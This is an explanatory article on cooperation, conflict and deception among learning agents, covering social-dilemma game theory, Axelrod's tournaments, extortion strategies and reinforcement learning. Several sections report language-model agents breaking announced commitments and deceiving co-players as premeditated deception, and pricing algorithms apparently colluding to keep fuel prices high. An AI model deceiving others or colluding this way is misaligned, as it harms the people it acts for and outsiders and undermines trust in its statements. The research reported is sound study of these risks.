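# Cooperation, conflict and deception among learning agents

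## What counts as cooperation, conflict and deception between learning agents?

A learning agent is a program that chooses actions and uses the results to change how it chooses. Some are little more than a table of numbers updated over a few thousand rounds of play. Others are language-model agents, which are large language models that take actions and exchange messages over many steps. When several agents share an environment, each one's success depends partly on the actions of its co-players, meaning all the other agents in the game, whether partners or rivals. Sometimes all the agents want the same thing, and sometimes one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Most situations lie in between, and game theorists call them mixed-motive games because the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

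AI researchers turned to mixed-motive games late, after long concentrating on chess, Go and poker, where players have no reason to cooperate. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) found that around 10 to 15 percent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 percent in economics papers. They proposed a field, cooperative AI, to study how individuals, human or machine, can improve their joint welfare, taking their preferences as given. They call aligning a machine's preferences with its owner's a "vertical" problem, which belongs mostly to alignment research. Cooperative AI deals with the "horizontal" problem that remains when several owners want different things. For example, two assistants that obey their owners perfectly can still compete for the same parking space.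 Dafoe and colleagues group the necessary skills into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and they warn that agents can use some of the same skills to exclude or coerce others.

### Two small games

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of conflict between individual and group interests. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate, giving up some of their own payoff to benefit the group, or defect, acting selfishly. Each cell of the payoff table lists the row player's payoff first.

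| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the co-player cooperates, defecting earns 3 points and cooperating earns 2. If the co-player defects, defecting earns 1 point and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns one point more in either case, so a player does not need to guess what the other will do. A strategy that is better whatever the co-player chooses is called dominant.

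A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. An outcome with one defector is not an equilibrium either, because the cooperator can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Only mutual defection is an equilibrium. A player who switches to cooperation there drops from 1 to 0. So two players who each reason correctly get 1 each, when both could have had 2. A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game like this one, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does.

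Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, separate two motives for defecting. Greed is the wish to exploit a cooperator (3 beats 2 in the table above), and fear is the wish not to be the one exploited (1 beats 0). The prisoner's dilemma contains both. The stag hunt contains only fear. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can settle for a hare. With the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use, the game looks like this:

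| | Co-player hunts stag | Co-player hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the stag hunt, a hunter has no reason to betray a partner who goes for the stag, because joining them gives 4 and hunting hare gives 3. Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare, so the better choice depends on how much a hunter trusts the other. If a hunter thinks the other will go for the stag with probability *p*, hunting stag is worth 4*p* on average and hunting hare is worth 1 + 2*p*, so stag is better whenever *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, where *p* is the chance that the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 1 + 2*p*, so defecting is better however much a player trusts their partner.

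Cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and bind nobody, can be enough to bring about cooperation in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma. A hunter who says "stag" and is believed does best by hunting the stag, so Dafoe and colleagues call the message self-committing. A player in the prisoner's dilemma who says "I will cooperate" and is believed still does best by defecting.

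### How the agents learn

Reinforcement learning is learning from reward by trial and error. The agent has a policy, a rule that says which action to take (or with what probability) in each situation. It acts, receives a number as its reward, and shifts the policy towards actions that turned out well. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*, and corrects the estimate after every step:

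*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) ]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and the maximum runs over the actions *a*′ available to the agent there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The bracket is the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the agent expected. In a single prisoner's dilemma with both estimates at zero, α at 0.1 and a co-player that cooperates, defecting once raises the estimate for defection to 0.3, and cooperating once raises the estimate for cooperation to 0.2. The agent mostly picks the action with the higher estimate, but occasionally picks at random to keep testing the alternative. The formula has no term for a co-player. An agent that learns this way, improving its own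 reward while treating its co-players as a fixed part of the environment, is called a naive learner.

A matrix game such as the prisoner's dilemma ends after each player makes one choice. A Markov game (also called a stochastic game) adds a state that changes. The current state and everyone's actions together determine the rewards and the probability of each possible next state, so an action can affect rewards much later. A matrix game is the special case with a single state. In Gathering, a Markov game that Leibo and colleagues built, two players collect apples that grow back, and each can fire a beam that removes the other player for a while after two hits. Firing earns no reward by itself. Cooperativeness in Gathering is a property of a player's whole policy, based on how often the player shoots, rather than of any single action. To recover a payoff table, the experimenters matched peaceful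 and aggressive policies against each other and recorded the returns, which formed a prisoner's dilemma. Agents learned these policies over 40 million training steps. They learned to shoot often where apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less often where apples were plentiful.

A repeated matrix game also fits this framework. In *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the state is the pair of actions from the previous round, so a policy can respond to the co-player's last action.

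Language-model agents can learn in two ways. One is further training, which changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output. The other is through the context, the text the model is given, while the weights stay fixed. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play ten rounds of various games. After each round, every agent wrote a trust score and a short assessment of each co-player, and the experimenters included these notes in its next round of planning. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, agents running Claude Opus 4.6 broke their word about what they would order 100 percent of the time in the first round and 6 percent of the time in the second, although their weights had not changed. It is less clear whether this counts as strategic learning, and Shi and colleagues allow that it may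 reflect rules of thumb that depend on the wording of the prompt. *Cooperative Agents*, part of a Cooperative AI Foundation teaching curriculum, divides agents into static ones, which stop developing once in use, and ones that continue learning. That distinction is blurred for a language model with frozen weights, which is nominally static but can still adapt during use.

### Conflict, miscoordination and collusion

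Conflict between learning agents is a failure to reach an outcome that all of them would prefer. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) define it as any outcome of a mixed-motive game that falls short of the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. They note that this is broader than ordinary usage, and it covers overfished lakes as well as lawsuits and wars. It is also narrower in one respect, because it excludes exploitation when the outcome lies on the frontier. In the prisoner's dilemma above, mutual defection is a conflict because both players would rather have 2 than 1. The outcome where a defector takes 3 and the cooperator gets nothing may be unfair, but it is not a conflict under this definition, because any change that helps the cooperator leaves the defector worse off.

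Hammond and colleagues list conflict as one of three ways groups of AI agents go wrong. The others are miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together, and collusion, where agents cooperate when they should not.

They illustrate miscoordination with a driving experiment. They fine-tuned one GPT-3.5 model on American rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Both models had the goal of letting the ambulance through, and each convention was sound on its own, but the two were incompatible. The fine-tuned pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

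Researchers study conflict with GovSim, a benchmark by Piatti and colleagues (2024) in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. Each agent gains by taking a little more, but all lose if the resource collapses. The best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of runs. Those models are now more than two years old, so this result is weak evidence about current systems. But the mechanism is general, because once one agent takes too much, others often respond by taking more.

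Collusion is cooperation between agents at the expense of outsiders or against the wishes of their principals, the people or firms they act for. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Margins then rose by 28 percent in markets with two competitors and by 9 percent across all markets with competition. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to keep prices up at drivers' expense, though the margins don't show how the programs arrived at their prices. The same kind of restraint that would have saved the lake hurts drivers when sellers use it to keep prices up.

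Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. But conflict and collusion come from the agents' objectives, and agents that pursue those objectives more skillfully may make both worse.

### Deception

To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one does not hold oneself. Applying this definition to a machine takes care, because nobody can look up what a program believes or intends. Ward and colleagues (2023) therefore defined belief and intention through behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definition and works through a small war game.

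A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats. A target sees that action and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller earns 2 if it is not attacked, plus 1 if its action suits its type, which means defending when strong and retreating when weak. A weak signaller that retreats reveals its type, is attacked and earns 1. If it defends, it looks the same as a strong signaller, avoids attack and earns 2. A weak signaller therefore always defends, and the target does not attack defenders because it knows that nine in ten are strong.

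Under the definition, a weak signaller that defends deceives the target. An agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed it to be true and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. The target holds off, as it would against a signaller it had seen to be strong, and it would have attacked one it had seen to be weak. It therefore believes, falsely, that the signaller is strong, and the signaller does not share that belief. An agent intends a result if it would have chosen a different policy had the result been guaranteed anyway. With no attack to fear, a weak signaller would retreat and collect 3, so it defends only for the effect on the target. The definition uses only actual and hypothetical choices, which suits systems whose inner workings are opaque. However, its notion of belief is rather coarse, since the target counts as believing that this defender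 is strong even if it knows that one defender in ten is weak.

An honest error is not deception, because the speaker shares the false belief. Some definitions in the AI literature are looser. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A later survey, also titled *AI Deception* (2025), defines it as inducing false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit the system. Neither definition requires the system to disbelieve what it conveys, so researchers can apply them without establishing what a language model believes. But both include cases that Ward and colleagues would leave out. For example, a chatbot that has learned to repeat a popular mistake because users reward it would count as deceptive under the looser definitions, even if it relies on the same mistake in its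 own work.

Bluffing is harder to separate from deception, and Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, counts it as a kind of deception. He defines a bluff as a deceptive move that the player would not have made if the opponent had known the truth. A large bet on a poor poker hand is an example, though it is not a lie, since a bet is not a statement. A bluff that everybody discounts does not deceive anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) discusses two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their limits and know this about each other. When one of them falsely says "That is the highest I can go", nobody is deceived, because the other does not believe it.

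The sources disagree about whether silence can be deceptive. Sobel calls a message deceptive if another available message would have brought the listener's beliefs closer to the truth, in a sense he defines precisely. By that standard, withholding some of the facts can deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the opposing view that keeping people ignorant is not deceiving them, because not knowing the capital of Estonia differs from thinking that it is Riga. Under the definition by Ward and colleagues, which falls between these positions, silence deceives when the co-player draws a false conclusion from it and the silent agent kept quiet for that purpose.

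Commitment breaking is acting otherwise than one publicly announced, and an observer can establish it without a theory of belief. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma announces that it will cooperate and then defects. If it meant what it said but changed its mind after hearing the co-player's announcement, it broke a commitment without setting out to deceive. To distinguish such cases from planned deception, Shi and colleagues have each agent write a private plan before it makes its announcement. If the agent plans to announce cooperation and then defect, and does so, they class the episode as premeditated deception. Their test compares the plan, the announcement and the action, and doesn't establish whether the co-player believed the announcement.

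## Why does meeting repeatedly make cooperation rational?

In a single prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains the extra point and the co-player cannot retaliate. If the same two players will probably meet again, the co-player can retaliate, and the defector may lose more in later rounds than it gained. The size of that loss depends on the continuation probability δ, the chance that another round follows the present one. Because the game may end first, a payoff one round ahead is worth δ times its face value, and a payoff two rounds ahead is worth δ² times. Earning 2 points in every round is therefore worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

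Grim trigger is the harshest form of retaliation. A player using it cooperates until the co-player defects once, then defects in every remaining round. Against such a player, steady cooperation earns 2/(1 − δ), while defecting earns 3 now and 1 in each later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2 for cooperation to be rational. A defector gains one point in the current round and loses one point in every later round. At δ = 1/2, the expected number of later rounds is one, so the expected loss equals the gain. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 20 points and immediate defection is worth 12.

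The threat is also credible, because once both players have switched to permanent defection, neither gains by cooperating alone. Game theorists call such an equilibrium subgame perfect, meaning that the strategies remain an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, even after a breach.

### The folk theorem

Grim trigger can support much more than mutual cooperation. According to the folk theorem, if δ is close enough to 1, an equilibrium exists for every pair of average payoffs that the players can reach by some pattern of play and that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. In the running example, a player can always secure 1 by defecting, so mutual cooperation qualifies because it gives each player 2. An arrangement also qualifies if both players cooperate in two rounds out of three and only one, always the same one, cooperates in the third. The favoured player then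 averages 7/3 and the other 4/3. The disadvantaged player still goes along with it, because the alternative is permanent defection, which pays 1 per round. One player does better than the other in most of these equilibria (*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*).

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents on the same payoff table. It also states a related theorem that if every player prefers a particular outcome to an equilibrium of the single game, repetition can sustain that outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium.

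The weakness of these results is that permanent defection remains an equilibrium too, at every value of δ. If the co-player will defect whatever happens, cooperating costs a point and brings nothing back. The theorem shows that cooperation can be rational, but it doesn't predict that players will cooperate. Suppose δ is 0.9 and each player chooses at the start between grim trigger and permanent defection. The row player's total payoffs are then:

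| | Co-player uses grim trigger | Co-player always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 20 | 9 |
| **Always defect** | 12 | 10 |

This is a stag hunt, so repetition has made the outcome depend on trust, which was irrelevant in the one-shot game. A little trust is enough here, since grim trigger is the better choice whenever the chance that the co-player also uses it is above 1/9. At δ = 0.6, that chance has to be above 2/3. Reaching the cooperative equilibrium can be hard in practice. Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation among language-model agents under repetition deteriorates drastically when co-players vary.

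### A known last round

The argument also needs an uncertain ending. Suppose both players know that the game lasts 200 rounds. Nothing follows round 200, so both defect in it. Since nobody's behaviour in round 199 can affect round 200, both defect in round 199 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that mutual defection is the only equilibrium for any known number of rounds.

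Real players rarely follow this reasoning all the way back. When the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a computer tournament in which matches were known to last 200 rounds, the eight best programs cooperated with each other almost throughout. The scores suggest that two of them defected in the last two rounds, which added almost nothing to their own scores but lowered their co-players' scores by about five points a match. A player who expects the other to cooperate until near the end does best by cooperating nearly as long, so the unravelling depends on each player expecting the other to reason back to the first round.

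### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod wanted to know how to play the repeated game well, and around 1980 he invited researchers to submit programs to play it. Each of the 14 entries played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. In each round, both programs scored 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and the other scored 0. The program with the most points overall won.

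The winner was tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's last action. It averaged 504 points a match, where uninterrupted cooperation would have earned 600. Axelrod published an analysis and held a second tournament with 63 programs, which tit-for-tat also won. This time he drew five match lengths at random and did not tell the entrants what they were.

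Axelrod credited tit-for-tat's success to four properties. It is nice, meaning it never defects first. It retaliates at once, so a co-player gains little by defecting. It forgives as soon as the co-player cooperates again, and its behaviour is clear enough for others to adapt to. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its co-player within a match, because it defects only after the co-player does. It won on total points by settling into cooperation with most opponents and losing little to the rest.

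Researchers dispute how far this result generalises. Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed the scores from the first tournament. They emphasise what Axelrod called kingmakers, weak programs that determined how the strong ones ranked. Tit-for-tat scored 597 points against a program named Downing, for instance, while six of the other seven nice programs scored between 158 and 309 against it. Rapoport and colleagues then tried all 756,756 ways of splitting the 15 programs into three groups whose winners met in a final. Tit-for-tat won only 11 percent of these tournaments, while two other nice programs won 30 and 25 percent.

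Those two programs appear to have defected in the last two rounds. When only nice programs remain, a few points at the end decide the ranking, because the eight nice programs' totals against one another lie within about five points of each other, out of nearly 4,800. The reanalysis therefore shows that first prize depended on the format, but it hardly shows that tit-for-tat plays badly. Rapoport and colleagues also note that tit-for-tat comes last if one counts matches won. This objection is weaker, because a player in a mixed-motive game wants a high payoff, not necessarily a higher one than the co-player's.

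Researchers can check the second tournament more directly because the entrants' code survives. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the original Fortran programs and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which originally placed third, won 31 percent, so with different random draws Axelrod might have announced another winner. When one to four newer strategies were added, tit-for-tat still won most often, taking 61 to 85 percent of the tournaments depending on how many were added.

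But the other programs in the tournament suited tit-for-tat, because the entrants had read about the first tournament and many wrote programs that resembled tit-for-tat or cooperated with it. On average the programs cooperated in 75 percent of rounds. When Knight and colleagues ran a tournament with 272 strategies, strategies that researchers had trained by machine took most of the top places. Borufsen's program, in 16th place, was the best of the original entries. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper and colleagues (2017) repeated a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, and tit-for-tat never won.

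A tournament can also reward something other than reciprocity. In 2004, a team of programs from Southampton University won the twentieth-anniversary tournament by working together, as Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2020) recount in *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*. After studying 195 strategies in 45,686 tournaments, they recommend adapting to how cooperative the others are. They also accept cleverness and a little envy, whereas Axelrod had advised players to be simple and not to envy a co-player's success.

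### What mistakes do to reciprocity

Axelrod's programs always carried out the action they chose. Real agents sometimes take the wrong action or misread what the other did, and tit-for-tat handles these errors badly. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. In the next round, the other player copies that defection, while the first copies the other's earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting, with an average payoff of 1.5 each per round, until one of them makes another mistake.

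The next mistake has two equally likely effects. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates instead, both return to cooperation. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects, both are stuck in mutual defection until a further mistake starts the alternation again. Over a long game the pair spends a quarter of the time in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection:

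¼ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 + ¼ × 1 = 1.5

Two players who chose each move by tossing a coin would also average 1.5 points a round. Making mistakes rarer only delays the drift to this average, so even a pair that errs once in a million rounds will reach it if the game goes on long enough. Grim trigger does worse, because after one mistake both players get 1 point a round from then on.

If a tit-for-tat player defects once by mistake, the other player does better to let it pass than to retaliate. Retaliating brings payoffs of 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, while letting it pass brings 2 in every round. At δ = 0.9, retaliating yields about 15.8 in total and letting it pass yields 20.

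Generous tit-for-tat plays like tit-for-tat, except that it cooperates after a defection with some probability *g*. If *g* is 1/3, a slip leads to two retaliations on average before somebody forgives. If *g* is too high, though, a co-player does better by always defecting than by cooperating. A constant defector receives 3 points when forgiven and 1 when not, or 1 + 2*g* on average, while a cooperator receives 2. So *g* can be at most 1/2 in the running example, even for very patient players.

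Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last action after a payoff of 2 or 3 and switches after 0 or 1. If two players using this strategy are cooperating and one defects by mistake, that player gets 3 and defects again, while the other gets 0 and switches to defection. After one round of mutual defection, in which both get 1, both switch back to cooperation.

Both repairs make a player easier to exploit. The table gives average payoffs per round in a long game with very rare mistakes and *g* = 1/3.

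| Strategy | Against its own kind | Against a permanent defector | What the defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | about 2 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | about 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

A permanent defector exploits win-stay, lose-shift in every other round, because the strategy returns to cooperation after each mutual defection. In the running example, this prevents it from being an equilibrium. A player who defects once earns 3 and then 1, instead of 2 and 2 from cooperating. The totals are equal, but the second round may never come, so defecting earns slightly more on average at every δ below 1. The strategy would deter a patient co-player from defecting only if the reward for mutual cooperation were a little above 2.

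The results also depend on which strategies are competing. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes a 1995 study in which Wu and Axelrod tested strategies modified to cope with errors against the 63 programs from the second tournament, with a 1 percent error rate. Generous tit-for-tat did well, as did contrite tit-for-tat, which does not retaliate when punished for its own mistakes. Win-stay, lose-shift did poorly. When Knight and colleagues introduced the same error rate, average cooperation in the original field fell from 75 to 65 percent, and Borufsen's program finished above tit-for-tat. Borufsen's program has extra rules for escaping mutual defection and alternating retaliation, which had been of little use in Axelrod's error-free matches.

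### Extortion

All the strategies so far either treat the co-player as an equal or give something away. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) proved that a simple strategy can force an unfair split on an opponent who is free to respond, which researchers had long assumed was impossible. They studied players whose probability of cooperating depends on which of the four possible outcomes occurred in the last round. Some choices of these four probabilities fix a straight-line relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the co-player does. Press and Dyson named these zero-determinant strategies because they found them by setting a determinant in the payoff formula to zero.

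Extortion uses such a relation to take the larger share of the gain. Suppose an extorter wants its surplus over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 to be three times the co-player's surplus. The construction rests on the fact that over a long game, the extorter's rate of cooperation is the same whether one counts from this round or the next. The change in its chance of cooperating from one round to the next must therefore average out to zero. The extorter sets each change equal to one seventh of

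(own payoff − 1) − 3 × (co-player's payoff − 1).

Because the changes average zero, this expression must average zero too, and that is exactly the three-to-one split. Filling in the running payoffs gives the full strategy:

| Last round (extorter, co-player) | Value of the expression | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | −2 | 1 − 2/7 = 5/7 |
| Cooperated, defected | −7 | 1 − 7/7 = 0 |
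| Defected, cooperated | 5 | 0 + 5/7 = 5/7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

The extorter always answers defection with defection, but answers cooperation with cooperation only five times in seven. Against a co-player who always cooperates, it therefore defects in 2/7 of rounds. It earns an average of 5/7 × 2 + 2/7 × 3 = 16/7 per round, or about 2.29, while the co-player earns 5/7 × 2 = 10/7, or about 1.43. Their surpluses over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 are 9/7 and 3/7, so the extorter's is three times as large. Tit-for-tat is the fair version of the same construction, with a factor of 1 instead of 3.

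The co-player can't escape the split by changing how it plays. Its payoff rises steadily with its own rate of cooperation, from 1 if it never cooperates to 10/7 if it always does. An agent that adjusts its play only to raise its own score therefore ends up cooperating fully, which also raises the extorter's score. This makes extortion well suited to exploiting learning agents. A longer memory doesn't help the co-player either, because Press and Dyson showed that against an opponent that remembers only one round, any long-memory strategy produces the same scores as some one-round strategy.

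The co-player can still refuse to cooperate, giving up 3/7 a round to deprive the extorter of 9/7. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Refusal makes sense only if the extorter might notice and lower its demands, because refusing a program that nobody will ever adjust just reduces the co-player's own payoff.

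An extorter can also gain only so much. As the extortion factor grows, the extorter's best possible payoff approaches 2.5 and the co-player's falls towards 1, leaving the co-player almost no reason to cooperate.

### Why extorters fail in populations

When two extorters with a factor of 3 play each other, each one's surplus would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both are zero. In play, they soon happen to defect in the same round, and after that neither ever cooperates again. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak made this point in an exchange with Press and Dyson on the website *Edge* (2012). A strategy that succeeds in an evolving population becomes more common and meets copies of itself more often, so extorters earn less as they spread.

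A mixed population of extorters and win-stay, lose-shift players illustrates the problem. In the running example, the row player's average payoffs are:

| | Against an extorter | Against win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Extorter** | 1.00 | 1.47 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 1.16 | 2.00 |

The extorter outscores win-stay, lose-shift in every match between them, by 1.47 to 1.16. But win-stay, lose-shift has the higher payoff in both columns, so it earns more on average whatever the mix of the two strategies. If strategies spread according to their payoffs, the extorters die out.

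Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, found the same pattern for a related zero-determinant strategy that fixes the co-player's score outright. It beat win-stay, lose-shift head to head but went extinct from every starting share they tried. Zero-determinant players did better when they could recognise each other by a tag and cooperate among themselves. In one example, tagged players could displace permanent defectors once they exceeded a fifth of the population. Adami and Hintze expect this advantage to be short-lived, because rivals can evolve to counteract the recognition.

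Generous zero-determinant strategies last longer. They tie the two payoffs to the mutual-cooperation payoff of 2, and when the players fall short of it, the generous player loses more. Stewart and Plotkin, in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), found that these strategies resist replacement by others in all but the smallest populations and can replace any non-cooperative zero-determinant strategy. Two generous players return to cooperation after a lapse, so the strategy doesn't do badly against itself.

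An extorter that never changes its strategy can still do well against an individual, even though extortion fails under evolution. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs that used either extortionate or generous strategies. When the game was long and the participants knew that their opponent was a computer, extortion earned more than generosity, and more than half of the extorters averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. The programs never had to play each other, and the participants had little to gain by resisting a machine.

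## Why do agents that learn only from their own rewards end up defecting?

Tit-for-tat and extortion are strategies that people specify in advance. A naive learner starts without a strategy and learns one from its own rewards, which leads it to defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose one agent cooperates with probability *p* and its co-player with probability *q*. Weighting the four payoffs by how often they occur gives the first agent's expected payoff per round:

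2*pq* + 0 × *p*(1 − *q*) + 3(1 − *p*)*q* + 1 × (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q* − *p*

Many reinforcement learning methods work by gradient ascent. They estimate how the expected payoff changes as the policy changes (the gradient) and take a small step in the direction that raises the payoff. Here the gradient in *p* is −1 for any *q*, so *p* falls to zero whatever the co-player does. The co-player's payoff is 1 + 2*p* − *q*, so *q* falls to zero as well.

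If both agents start by cooperating with probability 0.9, each earns an average of 1.9 points per round. If every update lowers both probabilities by 0.01, each agent gains 0.01 from its own change but loses 0.02 from the other's, so both payoffs fall by 0.01. After 90 updates, both always defect and earn 1. An agent that cooperates gives up 1 point so that the other player gets 2, and an agent that learns only from its own reward doesn't take the other player's gain into account. Language models become greedy in the same way when they train against each other by plain reinforcement learning.

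### Why repetition does not help by itself

Repetition can make cooperation rational, but only if the co-player reciprocates. Suppose the co-player cooperates with probability *q*₁ after the agent has cooperated and *q*₀ after it has defected. Cooperating now costs 1 point and raises the expected payoff of the next round by 2(*q*₁ − *q*₀). Since the next round happens with probability δ, cooperating pays when

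2δ(*q*₁ − *q*₀) > 1.

At δ = 0.9, cooperating earns more reward than defecting only if the gap between *q*₁ and *q*₀ is above 5/9, or about 0.56. Tit-for-tat has a gap of 1, so a learner that plays against it should discover that cooperating is better. In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) found that every Q-learning agent they tried learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat.

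Two untrained learners' choices barely depend on what the other did last, so neither gains much future cooperation by cooperating, and both learn to defect. After that, an agent that tries cooperating gets a reward of 0 instead of 1, which teaches it not to cooperate. An agent could escape by making its cooperation more conditional on the co-player's, which would give the co-player a reason to cooperate. But the agent would benefit only if the co-player's policy changed, and a naive learner treats that policy as fixed.

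A second problem is that the co-player's policy changes. Q-learning relies on an action in a given situation having the same average results over time. While the co-player is also learning, those results drift, and researchers call such an environment non-stationary. Suppose a Q-learner considers only the current round. If its co-player cooperates 90 percent of the time, its estimates approach 1.8 for cooperating and 2.8 for defecting. If the co-player then drops to 10 percent, the true values become 0.2 and 1.2, and the agent has to relearn both while the co-player keeps changing. It can't tell how much of the fall in its rewards came from its own actions.

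All of Sandholm and Crites's learners had more trouble against another learner than against tit-for-tat. They did best when they could see a longer history, stored their estimates in a lookup table instead of a recurrent neural network, and explored for longer. In *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games*, Meylahn (2021) analysed Q-learners that remember one round. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, there are exactly three absorbing states, which are combinations of strategies that the learners never leave. At some discount factors, the learners can also cycle without settling. So two such learners aren't guaranteed to settle, or to reach the best outcome for both if they do.

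### Gathering and Wolfpack

A learner in a matrix game only has to choose between two actions. In more complex environments it must also learn how to carry out its choice, and this changes which agents defect. Leibo and colleagues use the term "sequential social dilemma" for a Markov game with the payoffs of a social dilemma. Their agents were naive learners that used deep Q-networks, which replace the table of Q-values with a neural network.

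The same study that used Gathering, the apple game with the beam, also used a hunting game called Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set radius receives a reward. The reward is larger if both are there, because two wolves can better protect the carcass from scavengers. Defecting here means hunting alone. The wolves hunted together more often when the group bonus or the radius was larger. They learned to cooperate in two ways: some met first and then hunted, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

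Like Gathering, Wolfpack can produce the payoff table of a prisoner's dilemma, but agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by the difficulty of each behaviour. Hitting a moving rival with a beam is harder to learn than picking apples, and coordinating a hunt is harder than hunting alone, so the larger networks were better at defecting in Gathering and at cooperating in Wolfpack. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) reports that the larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering however scarce the apples were. These results are evidence against any general rule that more capable learners cooperate more, or that they cooperate less.

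In both of these games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more. This is surprising because in the folk theorem, players who care more about the future can sustain more cooperation. The benefit of removing a rival in Gathering comes only later, when the shooter has the apples to itself. Patience favours cooperation when defectors expect retaliation, but otherwise it can make defection with delayed rewards more attractive.

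### Changing the reward

One remedy is to change the rewards the agents learn from. The simplest version adds the co-player's payoff, multiplied by a weight *w*, to the agent's own. In the running game, the gradient becomes −1 + 2*w*, so the agent learns to cooperate when *w* is above one half. With *w* = 1, both agents maximise the sum of their payoffs and the gradient is +1.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gives several reasons why summing rewards falls short in larger groups. An agent receives reward for what its co-players did, so it struggles to learn what its own actions contributed and may become lazy. This gets worse as the group grows. The agents also adapt to the particular co-players they trained with, and in practice some agents may keep their rewards private.

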